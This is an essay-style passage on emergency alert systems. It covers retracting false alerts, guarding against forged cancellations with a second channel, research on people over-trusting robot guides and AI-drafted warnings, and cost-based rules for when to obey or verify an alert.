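A sensible deadline for a correction depends on what the false alert told people to do, and there is no established limit in minutes. A delay after "shelter indoors" mostly prolongs fear, but every minute after "evacuate" puts more cars on the road, so that correction should go out before most people have left. The 38 minutes it took in Hawaii would have been too long for either instruction.

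Officials also need to know that there is no danger before they can say so, and Hawaii's agency knew this within minutes. When officials know only that something has gone wrong with their system, they could send an interim message saying that they are checking the alert and that people should keep following it for now. This message would be true whatever the result of the check, and it would give people some of the information they want without sending them back into danger.

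*Are we safe yet?* (2025) tested the wording of follow-up messages in an online experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon. Participants imagined receiving an alert about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Some then saw no follow-up, some saw a message about the alert's status (for example, that it had expired or been cancelled), and some saw a message saying the danger had passed and what they could now do.

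Follow-up messages about either the danger or the alert made people less afraid and less angry, and improved their view of the agency's credibility and openness. On many measures, the message about the danger did significantly better than the one about the alert. "Alert cancelled" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the fire is out, that there was never a fire, or that a technician has stopped the message repeating. Agencies rarely send follow-ups, and when they do, they tend to write about the alert.

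The experiment dealt with dangers that had ended, so it is only indirect evidence about retracting a false alert, which requires more explanation. A retraction might read: "There is no flood on the Skagit River. You can return home. The county sent the 9:10 evacuation order by mistake during a test." The last sentence should help people judge the next warning, because they know that nobody broke in and that the river gauges were working. The UCL Warning Research Centre also recommends openness to limit scepticism. Explaining near misses in the same way could help with tornado warnings, where more than a third of interviewees associated false alarms with unjustified warnings.

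### When the retraction itself may be false

In Carnation, Washington, a siren is supposed to warn residents to flee if the 200-foot Tolt dam upstream fails. A crew working on the system set it off by accident, and it sounded for more than 40 minutes. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that a resident named Becker was standing in her driveway, thinking she was going to die, when a man who had seen a Facebook post leaned out of his car and told her it was "all false". She was not sure whether to believe him until a sheriff confirmed it. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years, which left residents with lingering stress and anxiety.

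Becker was right to hesitate, because believing the post could have killed her if it was wrong and the dam had failed. An official cancellation on her phone would have been more persuasive than a stranger's post, but she could not have relied on it if she had reason to think someone had broken into the alerting system. An intruder who can send a false warning through that system can probably also cancel a real one. A digital signature would expose a cancellation forged outside the system but not one sent from a stolen account.

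Suppose that for every 20 mistaken alerts officials retract, an intruder cancels one real warning. Someone who receives a retraction then has a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, of still being in danger. These numbers are invented, and forged cancellations are probably much rarer. Even so, someone who has already reached high ground after a warning about a failing dam loses very little by waiting ten more minutes for confirmation. A hospital that has moved its patients out can't wait as easily, because the patients may be at risk until they return.

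An alerting authority can reduce this problem by agreeing on a second channel in advance. A county might tell residents every year that it never ends an evacuation by phone alert alone, and that a named local radio station will also announce the end after calling the emergency office on a number the station already has. The county has to tell residents this before any emergency, because an intruder could use a forged alert to name a channel they control. A person at the station has to make the call, because equipment that automatically forwards alerts from the national gateway would repeat a forged cancellation.

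Until both channels agree, people should keep following the original instruction. The rule works differently in different situations:

| Situation | Phone retraction is enough | Radio must confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials retract a mistaken alert | People stop sheltering at once | People stop slightly later |
| An intruder cancels a real warning | People return to danger | People stay safe |
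| Officials retract a mistaken alert, but the radio station is off air | People stop sheltering at once | People shelter for longer than they need to |
| Officials wrongly believe that the danger has passed | People return to danger | People return to danger |

The main drawback is in the third row. An intruder could keep people out of their homes for longer by sending a false evacuation order and then blocking the radio station. For a flood or a dam failure, a longer evacuation is usually better than letting an intruder send people back with one stolen password. Where the evacuation itself is dangerous, as it may be for hospital patients, the authority should agree on a direct call-back number with the institution so that the institution does not have to depend on the radio.

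The second channel is also useful when officials have shut down the first. After Brazil's civil defence service took its platform offline, it could not use the platform to reassure people who had received the false alerts. An authority that has already told people where else to listen can shut down a compromised system and still correct the false alerts.

A second channel cannot fix the error in the last row. If the county in the dam engineer example wrongly assumed that the dam was sound, the radio station would ring the emergency office and get the same wrong answer. Someone has to look at the dam before an all-clear goes out on either channel.

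## When people follow a machine they have reason to doubt

Some people ignore true warnings, but others make the opposite mistake of obeying a machine that has just proved unreliable. The best-known evidence of this mistake comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech).

### The robot in the smoke

Paul Robinette and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would trust a robot to lead them out of a burning building. They paid volunteers, mostly students, $10 each and did not mention an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led the volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It led 13 people efficiently and another 13 by a roundabout route, with mistakes such as entering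 the wrong room and circling twice.

The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot lit up in red, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier.

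That total leaves out a few people. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology site, reported that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two others stayed in the room. If the two who stayed are counted, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot.

The researchers then tested what would stop people from following the robot. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the team, lists three follow-up conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and incorrect guidance (six people). Some volunteers saw the robot stop on the way to the room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down, and people still followed it in the smoke. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had come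 in, though only some of them headed for the dark room. Mistakes during the emergency itself were the only thing the researchers found that stopped anyone from following.

### Objections to the experiment

The sample was small, so even if all 13 people follow a robot that has performed badly, the true share who would do so could plausibly be as low as 75%. The volunteers were also mostly students at a technical university, who may trust technology more than most people.

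The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other doubts that the researchers raised. Volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Wagner's slides give some support to the first explanation, because the volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism. Volunteers who trusted the university to keep them safe would have had little reason to question the robot.

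Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds. The smoke was in the hallway people had come through, which was a reason to use a different exit. Few of them noticed the exit sign. The robot was the only guidance most of them saw, so they probably weren't choosing between a sign and a faulty robot.

In a field study by Serena Booth and colleagues, which Wagner also summarises, the students did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not playing along. Shortly after a warning about security, they met a robot trying to get through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. This is good evidence that people can doubt a machine and still comply with it, although the study did not involve an evacuation.

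### Later evacuation experiments

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. This larger study supports the finding that people follow robots in person, but it doesn't appear to have tested whether they still follow one that has already made mistakes.

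Online experiments suggest the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) offered people a robot guide through a virtual maze, then again through another maze. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had performed badly, and people who lost trust mostly stopped using it. But people had to recognise the failure first, and in pilot tests some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes before realising it was lost.

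Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, gave 480 online participants 40 seconds to escape from a simulated office. A robot either led them to the exit or stood still and pointed to another robot further on. Some participants had seen the robot move in a figure of eight beforehand, and some saw a crowd run the other way.

| What the robot did | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
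|---|---|---|
| Led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the robot led the way alone, people were 15 percentage points less likely to follow it if it had made a mistake earlier, though with about 60 people in each group that difference could be due to chance. When a crowd was present, the same mistake made people 33 points less likely to follow the robot. People seem to act on their doubts mainly when they can see an alternative.

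The crowd's advantage shrank when the robot gave a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the same office, crowd and earlier mistake. With no message, 12% of people followed the robot. When it asked people to follow "because I know the closest exit", 44% did. The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive explanation gave people a false reason to prefer the robot's exit. When the robot said "because I am a robot", which explains nothing, 25% followed, but the increase over no message was not statistically significant.

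The gap between the online and physical results may come from the smoke, the noise and the robot standing in the doorway. The Georgia Tech team suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Simulation alone probably doesn't account for the gap, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people in immersive virtual reality chose exits much as people in a real building did.

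Researchers can also use virtual reality to test whether people follow a robot because they feel obliged to. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a simulated campus shooting in which a robot first tells participants that they can go anywhere and use any exit, then makes two obvious navigation errors. For some participants, the robot switches itself off before the shooting, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers wrote that participants took the simulation seriously, but their workshop paper gives no figures for how many followed the robot.

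Most of these studies come from one network of researchers. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees, and its robot influenced only about 12% of them. He also warned against assuming that laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. It is fairly safe to conclude that people will often follow a robot in person when it is the only guide they notice, but much less certain that they would follow it as readily in a real fire after seeing it fail.

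### Wrong instructions and missing alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An official who approves a machine's order to evacuate the wrong valley commits an error of commission. It is an error of omission if a river gauge sticks at a low reading and the official ignores heavy rain because the screen shows no alarm.

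Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing prompts anyone to check. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI system set to one task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and that a person who trusts the system will then find it hard to notice. For example, a tool that summarises flood reports might leave out a chemical leak that one caller mentioned. Requiring an official to approve every warning would not help, because the official would receive no draft about the leak.

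Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured errors of commission in a simulated drone mission with 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot that had told them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

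When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. They were right in 72.1% of rounds before hearing from it, but in only 53.8% after it disagreed. They still used some judgement, because their accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had been equally likely to give up right and wrong answers. People who kept their answers had also been more confident to begin with.

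AI can mislead people in more familiar work too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online workers made tutoring decisions while seeing an AI system's suggested answers. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. Some would have been wrong without the suggestion, but a group that saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

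Many experiments probably exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Emergency officials have a strong reason to get a warning right, but an official in a small county may order an evacuation only once in several years and so have little chance to become expert at it.

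In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant described blindly following an AI adviser. This is only weak reassurance, because people may not realise how much advice has influenced them. The advice also concerned moral choices, and several participants said they distrusted a computer's morals. One still called the adviser "useful for intel", and officials are more likely to treat a forecast river level as intelligence than as moral advice.

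### Reliance on AI under time pressure

Recent work suggests that people rely on machines somewhat more when hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants in a pathology study shifted their estimates towards an AI system's, with and without time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This modest increase covers reliance on both good and bad advice. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance on tools, and calls that evidence robust.

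*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. This increase was not statistically significant, so it shows only that high stakes can't be relied on to make people sceptical. Across the experiment, people who deliberated for longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, which in an emergency could mean stopping a correct evacuation order.

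### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose a county's software drafts warnings, an official has to approve each one, and one draft in 100 contains a serious error. An official who approves everything will be right 99 times out of 100 and will send alerts faster than a colleague who checks each draft. The colleague may go months without finding an error, and during that time the checks will seem only to delay the alerts.

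Rejecting a draft also takes more work than approving it, because the official has to redraw the area, rewrite the text and justify the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. The confirmation prompt in Hawaii had a similar weakness, because clicking yes was part of every drill.

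A county that counts the official as an independent check may therefore think its system is much safer than it is. If officials caught 90% of the bad drafts, one alert in 1,000 would go out with a serious error. If they let through 66%, the tutors' error rate, about one in 150 would. Tutoring is a different job, but the comparison shows how much the risk depends on how often officials catch bad drafts, which most agencies have probably never measured.

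According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The robot in the drone experiment told people it was fallible, and they still deferred to it more often than not.

### Changes that can help

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A county could ask the official to mark the danger area on a map before the software shows its own version and highlights the differences. But the people in the drone experiment had also decided first, and they still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. An early judgement is therefore more useful if the software records it and the official responds to a large disagreement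 by consulting another person or checking the river again.

Deciding first also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes earlier work in which people under time pressure responded faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice at the start. An official who has a day to prepare for a flood has time to make an independent judgement. When a tornado is already on the ground, it may be better to show the draft at once and concentrate on checking the software before emergencies happen.

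Showing the reasons for a draft can help or harm. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph about why people should leave the valley is hard to check and may have the same effect as the robot's claim about the closest exit. The latest gauge reading, a photograph of the river and the number of people inside the mapped area take seconds to check.

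An agency could also plant drafts with known errors among the real ones. If officials caught six out of ten, the agency could estimate that they miss roughly four in ten real errors. Officials would also learn at once when they had approved a planted error. None of the experiments above tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. One risk is that a planted draft could go out as a real alert, since Hawaii's false alert began as a drill. The software would have to block planted drafts from reaching the gateway, whatever the official clicked.

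A faulty tool may still influence its users after it is switched off. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. An agency that withdraws a compromised drafting tool should therefore retrain the people who used it, or at least have someone who did not use it review their next few warnings.

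### Why people ignore true warnings and obey bad machines

The same person could stay at home during a real flood and follow a faulty robot down a corridor, because the two situations have almost nothing in common except that both involve an instruction.

| | Evacuation order on a dry street | Robot in a smoky hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Visible urgency | The river is out of sight | Smoke and an alarm |
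| Other people | Neighbours are staying at home | Often nobody else to copy |
| Cost of acting | Leaving home, perhaps for days | A short walk |
| Alternative | Staying put | An exit sign that few people noticed |

Trust in the sender may matter less than these conditions. A person can think poorly of the robot and still follow it because doing so takes little effort and they see no alternative. Someone who thinks well of the county can still stay home because leaving is expensive and the street is dry. Other people can influence the decision either way. The simulated crowd drew people away from the robot, but a crowd already following it would probably have led more people to follow.

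Distrust of officials may also lead some people to consult machines. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 imaginary situations. Those who trusted other people less were more likely to choose AI. The students were not facing emergencies, so the result is only weak evidence that someone who dismisses a county's evacuation order might accept a chatbot's opinion of it.

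A bad instruction is most dangerous during a real emergency. On a calm day, the weather and the neighbours give people reasons to doubt a forged evacuation order. During a wildfire, people can see smoke, are already frightened, and may know only one road out. If a compromised system sends them down the wrong road, the smoke will seem to confirm the message, though it shows only that there is a fire and may not show which road is safe.

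## When to act before checking

On the evening of 29 November 2026, sirens along the coast of Washington State told people to get to high ground because of a tsunami, but no tsunami was coming. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for that area but not for Washington. Staff at the state's emergency management agency saw the warning and set off the sirens "before fully understanding" it, a spokesperson said in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026).

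The staff should have checked first, but the people who heard the sirens were right to leave at once. Even a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is closer to Washington, would give the outer coast more than three hours before the first waves, so the staff could have spent five minutes reading the warning with almost no added risk. Residents had no way of knowing how long they had. They had only the sirens and a spoken announcement that one man in Ocean Shores could not make out, according to KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026).

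Whether to check first depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what each kind of mistake would cost.

### How likely an alert is to be real

Take an invented town on a river. A dangerous flood comes once in 50 years on average, and 95% of these floods trigger an alert. False alerts, whatever their cause, come once in 10 years. Over 1,000 years the town would have 20 floods, 19 of them with an alert, and 100 false alerts. Only 19 of the 119 alerts would be real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer from the yearly rates:

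P(real, given an alert) = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.1) ≈ 0.16

The town's system detects 95% of floods, but five out of six alerts are false because floods are so rare. The detection rate is easily confused with the chance that an alert is real.

Other evidence can change the figure quickly. Before anyone looks outside, the odds are 19 to 100 that the alert is real. Suppose two days of heavy rain are ten times as likely before a real alert as before a false one. After such rain, the odds rise to 190 to 100, a probability of about 66%.

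A 16% chance may still justify acting on the alert if ignoring a real one would do much more harm than responding to a false one. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith point out that the villagers in Aesop's fable stopped answering the boy at a false alarm ratio of about 67%, apparently without weighing a wasted trip against the loss of the sheep.

### The cost of each mistake

An alert can be real, an honest error or malicious. Call the probabilities of these r, e and m, which add up to 1. "Real" here means true in the earlier sense, instruction included. Suppose also that a reliable check is available but takes a few minutes. The table shows what a person loses by each choice:

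| | Act now | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Real (r) | Nothing extra | D, the extra loss caused by the delay |
| Honest error (e) | c, the cost of obeying for no reason | Nothing |
| Malicious (m) | h, the harm the instruction does | Nothing |

Checking first loses rD on average, and acting now loses ec + mh. It is therefore better to act now when

rD > ec + mh

The formula omits the effort of obeying a real alert because the person makes that effort either way, and checking first only delays it by a few minutes.

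Some models of warnings, such as the one for intelligence analysts in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), assume that a response costs the same whether the alert is true or false. This is reasonable for honest errors, since a wasted drive to high ground uses about as much time and petrol as a necessary one. The assumption fails for malicious alerts, because an attacker can choose an instruction for the damage that following it will do.

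A common defence of cautious warnings also doesn't apply to malicious instructions. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, compares a warning about a disaster that never comes to fire insurance on a house that never burns down. The comparison works well for a careful forecast. But unlike paying an insurance premium, following a malicious evacuation order can expose people to disaster, for example by sending a family into the path of a flood.

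### Two worked examples

The numbers below are invented. One unit of loss is roughly the nuisance of spending a short time indoors for nothing.

| | Shelter indoors | Leave by a named road before a slow flood |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alert is real (r) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of an honest error (e) | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Chance that it is malicious (m) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Extra loss from delay (D) | 1,000 | 20 |
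| Cost of obeying an honest error (c) | 1 | 5 |
| Harm from obeying a malicious alert (h) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average loss from checking first (rD) | 100 | 18 |
| Average loss from acting now (ec + mh) | 0.9 | 20.4 |
| Better choice | Act now | Check first |

How much proof people need before acting depends on what the instruction asks them to do as well as on how credible the alert is. People should obey the order to shelter even though it is probably false. Given the harm assumed here from sheltering needlessly and from ignoring a real danger, obeying is the better choice as long as the chance of a real danger is above about one in 1,000. The evacuation order is very probably real, but people should still check it, because the flood is slow enough to give them time and an attacker could have chosen the road.

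The sheltering result is secure, since the two losses differ by a factor of more than 100. The evacuation result is close. Leaving at once would be better if the water were rising a little faster, so that delay lost 23 units instead of 20, or if the chance of malice were below about 1.8%. Even 1.8% is high for American phone alerts, since the FCC knew of no real forgery as of June 2026. If one alert in 1,000 were malicious and the chance of a real flood stayed at 90%, obeying would lose about 1.5 units on average and checking would still lose 18. For most evacuation orders today, then, the rule supports leaving at once, as the emergency manager advises.

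### Low-regret and harmful instructions

An instruction is low-regret if people lose little by obeying it, even when the alert is false. Moving away from windows and walking uphill are usually low-regret, and an attacker gains little by sending these instructions. Instructions that send people down a particular road, gather them in one place or move them away from protection are much more useful to an attacker.

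In June 2025, a sender called "OREFAlert" imitated the Israeli military's Home Front Command and texted people in Israel to stay out of bomb shelters because of possible terrorist attacks there, The Jerusalem Post reported. The fake texts arrived during a new wave of Iranian missile strikes, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Someone already in a shelter would have risked little by staying there while checking the text, since an attack on that shelter was unlikely, but could have died by obeying it. In general, an instruction to give up protection during a known danger, including an all-clear, needs more proof than an instruction to take protection.

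An instruction that is low-regret in one place can be deadly in another. Staying indoors is sensible during a nearby chemical leak, but not when the building is failing. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, cite the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when employees were told to stay in the stricken building. Survivors' accounts suggest that disobeying saved some lives.

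An alert can also correctly identify a danger but recommend the wrong response. Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah, and his colleagues argue that officials must decide together whom to warn, when, and what to tell them to do. Insurance Journal's *Hazard Warnings* (2016) gives their example of warning the right group at the right time but recommending the wrong action.

### The threshold for ordering an evacuation

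Officials make a similar comparison before they send an order, and decision analysts have studied their choice in much more detail than the recipient's. As in the road-salting example, analysts usually calculate the break-even probability by dividing the cost of evacuating by the loss it would avoid.

Break-even probabilities can be very low. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) calculated them for the Auckland Volcanic Field in New Zealand:

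| Value placed on a life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28% | 0.83% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68% | 2.05% |

At the lowest of these thresholds, an official should evacuate people when the chance that the volcano will affect them is about one in 360. The threshold triples when the evacuation lasts three times as long, because the evacuation then costs three times as much. The threshold also depends heavily on the value someone places on a life, which volcano monitoring can't determine.

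Hurricane officials have to accept frequent false alarms for a similar reason. Eva Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* modelled storm tracks from historical records. According to Kim and Bickel's (2008) summary, if officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms.

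Officials can check whether an evacuation is needed by waiting for the next forecast. Forecasts improve as the storm approaches, but waiting uses up time that people need to get out. Regnier (2020) found in *What Is Six Hours Worth?* that for some places that need 48 to 72 hours to evacuate, each six hours cut from that time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A city that can empty its coast faster therefore has longer to check, so extra road capacity and prepared shelters help protect against false orders as well as storms.

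Public doubt affects the official's threshold too. Rigos and colleagues model evacuation as a game between an authority, which receives an imperfect signal of danger, and a resident, who sees only whether the authority has given an order. The resident should leave if the chance of danger is higher than the cost of leaving divided by the harm that leaving would prevent. The authority pays to issue the order, including for police and emergency crews, whether or not anyone obeys.

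Suppose leaving does 1 unit of harm to each resident who leaves, issuing the order does another 1 unit per resident whether or not they obey, and leaving prevents 50 units of harm per person if the danger is real. If everyone obeys, the authority should give the order when the chance of danger is above 4%. If only a quarter obey, the threshold rises to 10%, because issuing the order does the same harm but protects fewer people. An authority may therefore be slower to give orders if residents often ignore them. The game does not include an attacker. It also assumes that residents cannot leave without an order, so it fits a bomb threat better than a fire that people can see. Rigos and colleagues conclude that announcing drills in advance and detecting threats more accurately would both help.

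An official also has to consider the cry wolf effect, in which false alerts make people less likely to heed later ones. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) included it in an early model of warning systems because a longer lead time usually brings more false alerts. A resident deciding whether to leave tonight has no reason to consider this effect.

### Attackers choose their moment

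Past rates are a reasonable guide to storms and honest mistakes, but a poor guide to attacks. If a county has sent 300 alerts without a forgery, that record alone can't rule out a forgery rate as high as 1%. Even that limit assumes that the future will be like the past, which may not hold once a group has stolen a password.

Attackers can also wait until their message will do the most harm. A text telling people to avoid shelters does little harm when no attack is under way. Fake Home Front Command messages reached Israelis during missile sirens one Thursday morning, according to All Israel News' *Cyber Directorate warns of fake Home Front messages amid Iranian phishing campaign*. Such timing raises h when real alerts are also most common and delay is most dangerous.

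It helps to estimate the chance of malice for the particular instruction rather than for alerts in general. An attacker who wants to injure people is unlikely to tell them to move away from the windows, so most of the risk comes from the few instructions that could cause serious harm if followed. An attacker who only wants to frighten or embarrass people may send anything, such as the alien alert in Brazil, but obeying it may do little harm.

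### When the check gives the wrong answer

The rule above assumes a reliable check, and few people have one. In the flood example, suppose the person answering the phone dismisses one in 50 real floods as a false alarm, and a family that stays home as a result loses 500 units. The average loss from checking first rises from 18 to about 27, which is more than the 20.4 from leaving at once. A small error rate is enough to reverse the advice because dismissing a real flood is much worse than leaving a few minutes late.

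A check can also return no answer. OPB quoted Pacific County's emergency agency as saying that the false sirens in Washington made it very difficult to gather information: "There was never a threat, so there was no information to gather." Residents who looked for news of a tsunami found none, but that could also have happened if the tsunami was real and the news was slow. Anyone who decides to check should therefore set a time limit in advance and obey the instruction if no answer has come by then, unless obeying could be very dangerous.

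### When everyone checks or everyone leaves

Calling the emergency services to check a warning doesn't work when a whole city does it at once. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2018) reported that Honolulu police counted about 2,000 calls to 911 after the false missile alert in Hawaii. An early account, MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018), had put the number on the island of Oahu at more than 5,000. At one minute per call, 20 operators would have needed 100 minutes to answer even the lower number of calls, and could have answered only about 300 within the 15 minutes a missile might take to arrive.

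Many calls never connected, according to FCC findings in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The state agency had access to priority phone services designed to work through congestion, but no employee reported using them. For callers who did get through, the operators would have been a fairly good source. A police spokeswoman said they knew within ten minutes that the alert was false, slightly before the state's first public denial. A recorded message or a web page could have given thousands of people that answer at once and left the lines free for other emergencies.

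Obeying an instruction to evacuate can also cause harm when many people do it at once. Leaving Ocean Shores takes one household an hour or two, but when much of the town of about 8,000 people left at once, traffic came to a standstill. One resident told KIRO 7 that she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over space on the road. In Ilwaco, a city councillor heard reports of minor collisions. Larger evacuations can be deadly, and Domestic Preparedness notes that people died while evacuating Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005.

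Obeying therefore has greater drawbacks when more people obey. So does checking first, because a family that spends ten minutes on the phone may then join the back of an hour-long queue. This gives each family a reason to leave at once, even though the town would do better if people on the lowest ground left first. Households can't arrange that on their own, but officials can plan the order of departure and, when the hazard allows, send instructions to one zone at a time.

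### Taking part of the action while checking

People often don't have to choose between obeying an instruction and checking it. A family can walk uphill while one of them looks for news, or go indoors and then turn on the radio. Domestic Preparedness similarly notes that officials may treat evacuating everyone and keeping everyone indoors as the only options when a more targeted choice is available.

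Partial action changes the numbers in the rule. In the flood example, checking first was the better choice, with an average loss of 18. If the family loads the car during the check, the delay might cause a loss of 5 units instead of 20, and the average loss falls to 4.5. Alternatively, the family could leave at once for high ground by a road they already know to be safe, instead of trusting the sender's route. If that reduced the harm from a malicious order from 1,000 units to 20, the average loss from leaving would be only 0.8. This depends on local knowledge, so a visitor who knows only one way out has a stronger reason to check.

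Some American schools have made partial action a procedure because attackers have used fire alarms to draw pupils into the open. The Illinois Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Life Safety and Security Options Related to Fire Alarm Activation in Illinois* (2018) and the Indiana State Fire Marshal's *Guidance to Schools for Unplanned Fire Alarms* both describe this tactic. The State of Tennessee's *Fire Alarm Delayed Evacuation Response Guidance* warns that smoke from gunfire could also set off the detectors accidentally and send pupils towards the gunman.

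In Indiana, a school with a suitable alarm system may investigate before it evacuates. A trained official must acknowledge the alarm and start investigating within 15 seconds, while everyone else stays secured in place. After three minutes, the school must evacuate unless someone has verified a shooter on the property, according to the Indiana State Fire Marshal. Alarm systems of this type sound the general alarm automatically if nobody responds within the 15 seconds or if another detector senses fire.

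This is a good model for other institutions. One trained person checks the alarm, so hundreds of people don't all try to at once. The delay has a fixed limit, and if the check fails, the school obeys the alarm. The Arkansas district where attackers used a fire alarm in a 1998 school shooting has a stricter rule. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in 2018 that nobody there leaves for an unannounced alarm until a staff member has checked. Without a time limit, a rule like that could be dangerous if the staff member never reported back.

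Even a three-minute delay needs justifying, because such attacks are rare. According to the International Association of Fire Chiefs' position statement *Maintaining Building and Fire Safety During Active Assailant Events*, fire services responded to more than 150,000 alarms in educational buildings in 2015. Suppose one of those had been a lure and 1,500 had been real fires. Ignoring interrupted lessons, the delay would be worthwhile only if a lure did more than 1,500 times as much harm as three extra minutes in an average fire. That is possible, because most school fires are probably small, but not obvious. The case for delay is weakest in an old building where fire could spread quickly.

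### Official advice and the case against checking

Governments mostly tell the public to act first. The British government's *About Emergency Alerts* tells people to stop what they are doing and follow the instructions, although drivers should find somewhere safe and legal to stop before reading the alert. FEMA's *Types of Alerts* tells people to follow the advised action and says they can get more details from local authorities, news or trusted social media. In Canada, Alert Ready's *What should I do if I receive an emergency alert?* asks people to "take action safely".

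American advice once put more weight on checking other sources. *What is the Commercial Mobile Alert System (CMAS) and Wireless Emergency Alerts*, a page from when alerts were limited to 90 characters, said the best response was to check radio, television or other sources for more specific information. By 2013, *Warning Systems & Signals*, on the government's Ready.gov site, told people to follow the advised action and then seek details. The site's later *Emergency Alerts* page explains that FEMA does not review, edit or approve local alerts, but offers no way to check whether one is genuine. The British site lists current alerts, so people can check there. Checking takes only seconds, but if officials are slow to update the list, someone could read "no current alerts" and dismiss a real one.

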